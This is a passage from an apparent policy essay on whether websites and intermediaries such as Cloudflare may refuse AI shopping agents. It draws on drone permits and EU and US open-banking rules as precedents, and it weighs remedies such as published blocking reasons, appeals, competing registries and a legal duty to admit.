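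Cloudflare loses nothing directly when an agent ignores an airline's advertisements, so it doesn't share the airline's motive for refusing. It benefits when agents and websites use its services to identify and pay each other. One of its engineers co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, and the company decides which operators join its signed-agents list. About a fifth of the 10,000 most popular websites used its services in 2024.

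That combination makes a single decision matter much more. An operator that only Williams-Sonoma refuses can still shop everywhere else. But if half of those 2,000 sites admitted only agents on the list, an operator whose application was rejected would lose access to 1,000 of them, even though none of those sites' owners had considered its agent.

Agent Community, a group that promotes an open web for agents, criticises the programme as centralised and curated. The group accepts that vetting and traffic minimums make the list more trustworthy for Cloudflare's customers, but argues that these requirements disadvantage new and niche agents and help Cloudflare protect its market position. It gives no example of a reputable agent that Cloudflare turned away, so its criticism is about what could happen under the programme. If the traffic minimum were higher than 300 people produce, even an honest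 reviewer would exclude a useful agent with 300 users.

Cloudflare responds that anyone can implement the standards it uses. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, the company calls itself "one option, not the whole stack" and maintains that its own products get no privileged access. It has left its own remote browser off its verified bots list, which is some evidence for this. But although anyone can sign a request, a site that relies on Cloudflare's list may still block an agent that has a valid signature but isn't on the list.

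In April 2026 Cloudflare wrote, "No single gatekeeper should control participation." It was referring to the issuers of anonymous credentials in a system it was still helping to design. If the same principle were applied to signed agents, Cloudflare's list would be one of several, and sites could easily accept agents from the others. Cloudflare's customers can already override its decisions or switch to another filtering company, but they have little reason to do either for an agent they have never heard of.

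### Permits and small drone operators

A permit system can also shut out small operators without anyone misusing it. *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations*, a 2026 opinion article in Commercial UAV News, predicts that the proposed US drone rules will favour large, well-funded companies because approval will depend on an organisation's safety systems, records and data connections as well as the pilot's skill. Small operators may have to work through a larger company's platform or leave the market.

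The mechanism is plausible because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the number of flights. If a safety manager, software and record-keeping cost $100,000 a year, a company that makes 50,000 flights pays $2 a flight, and one that makes 500 pays $200.

The article offers no measurements, and the proposal's simpler permit for lower-risk operators would reduce the burden. The existing waivers also burden small companies, since according to the article they are too cumbersome for routine long-distance flights. The article suggests that small operators share safety systems and data services through regional cooperatives, which could work for agents too. Ten small developers could share one audited signing service, though a ban on one might then affect the other nine.

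### Open banking as a duty to admit

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since 2018, gives customers the right to use certain outside companies with their online payment accounts, and banks have to give those companies access.

1. A national regulator licenses the company, or registers it if it will only read account data. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.
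2. The customer gives consent and proves their identity to the bank.
3. The company identifies itself to the bank.
4. The bank provides the data or makes the payment. It can't insist on a contract with the company, and it can't treat the order worse than one from the customer without an objective reason.

The bank may refuse a company only for objectively justified and well-evidenced reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must report the refusal to the regulator and, normally, to the customer. These conditions make it hard for a bank to use security as a pretext for keeping out a competitor.

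Some banks obstructed other companies' access to customer accounts even though the EU's PSD2 directive required them to allow it. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion on these obstacles, which included asking companies to register again with the bank and asking customers to type in their account numbers. PSD2 remains in force, and in November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new rules to replace it.

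The US nearly put a narrower version into force. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have made banks share account data, free of charge, with companies their customers had authorised. A bank could have refused because of a specific risk, but only if it applied the same standard consistently. The rule exempted banks with assets of $850 million or less. Banks sued, the bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. JPMorgan had already begun to negotiate fees, and Plaid, the provider Muse uses, agreed in September 2025 to pay the bank for access.

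PSD2 gives rights only to supervised companies. An agent's operator can benefit by getting a licence or by working with a company that has one. The bank's competitors would then no longer depend on its goodwill, though a hobbyist's agent would still need someone else's permission.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to require sites to publish their reasons for blocking agents. A shop could list the agents it blocks, the problem with each and what would get the block lifted, without revealing how its filter works. A company could still give a vague reason, but an agent's operator can fix a specific problem such as "does not sign its requests", and outsiders can check it. Williams-Sonoma tells customers only that agents need written permission, and it publishes no standard for getting it.

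Equal terms for outside agents would help where a site has its own assistant. If Amazon lets Alexa buy a laptop when the price falls, it could let an outside agent do the same with the same spending limit. Amazon could also reasonably require the outside agent to identify itself and use a separate sign-in, because those conditions address a risk Alexa doesn't create. Equal fees would be less effective. If Amazon charged every agent $5 an order, Meta would pay $5 for each order its agent placed, but Alexa's fees would stay within Amazon.

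An appeal is most useful against mistakes like Target's. The agent's operator should bring it, since otherwise thousands of users would each have to prove the same thing. Sites could handle most appeals themselves, but an intermediary whose list affects 1,000 sites should also offer review by somebody outside the company. Attackers would appeal too, so the agent might have to stay blocked during the review.

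Several competing registries would weaken any one company's control, provided that sites accept more than one. If each site accepted only one, small developers could be worse off. For example, if five registries each charged $2,000 a year and different sites required different registries, an agent operator would have to pay $10,000 a year to reach every site. Letting agent operators choose any one registry would avoid this, but they would then favour the least demanding. Sites would therefore need to share records of the trouble agents cause and stop accepting registries whose agents often cause it.

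A legal duty to admit agents that meet a standard is the strongest remedy and the hardest to justify for ordinary shops. US antitrust law seldom creates such a duty. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose whom it deals with. Congress could create the duty by statute. PSD2 suggests that the statute would need a licence for agent operators, someone to pay for losses, a short list of permitted reasons for refusal and a regulator to check them. The statute could also exempt small sites and let others charge agents the cost of serving them.

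The argument that site operators would misuse the power to refuse agents is strongest for services that people can't easily replace, such as a bank account or a government tax portal. If Williams-Sonoma won't sell a saucepan to a customer's agent, the customer can send the agent to another shop or buy the saucepan without it.
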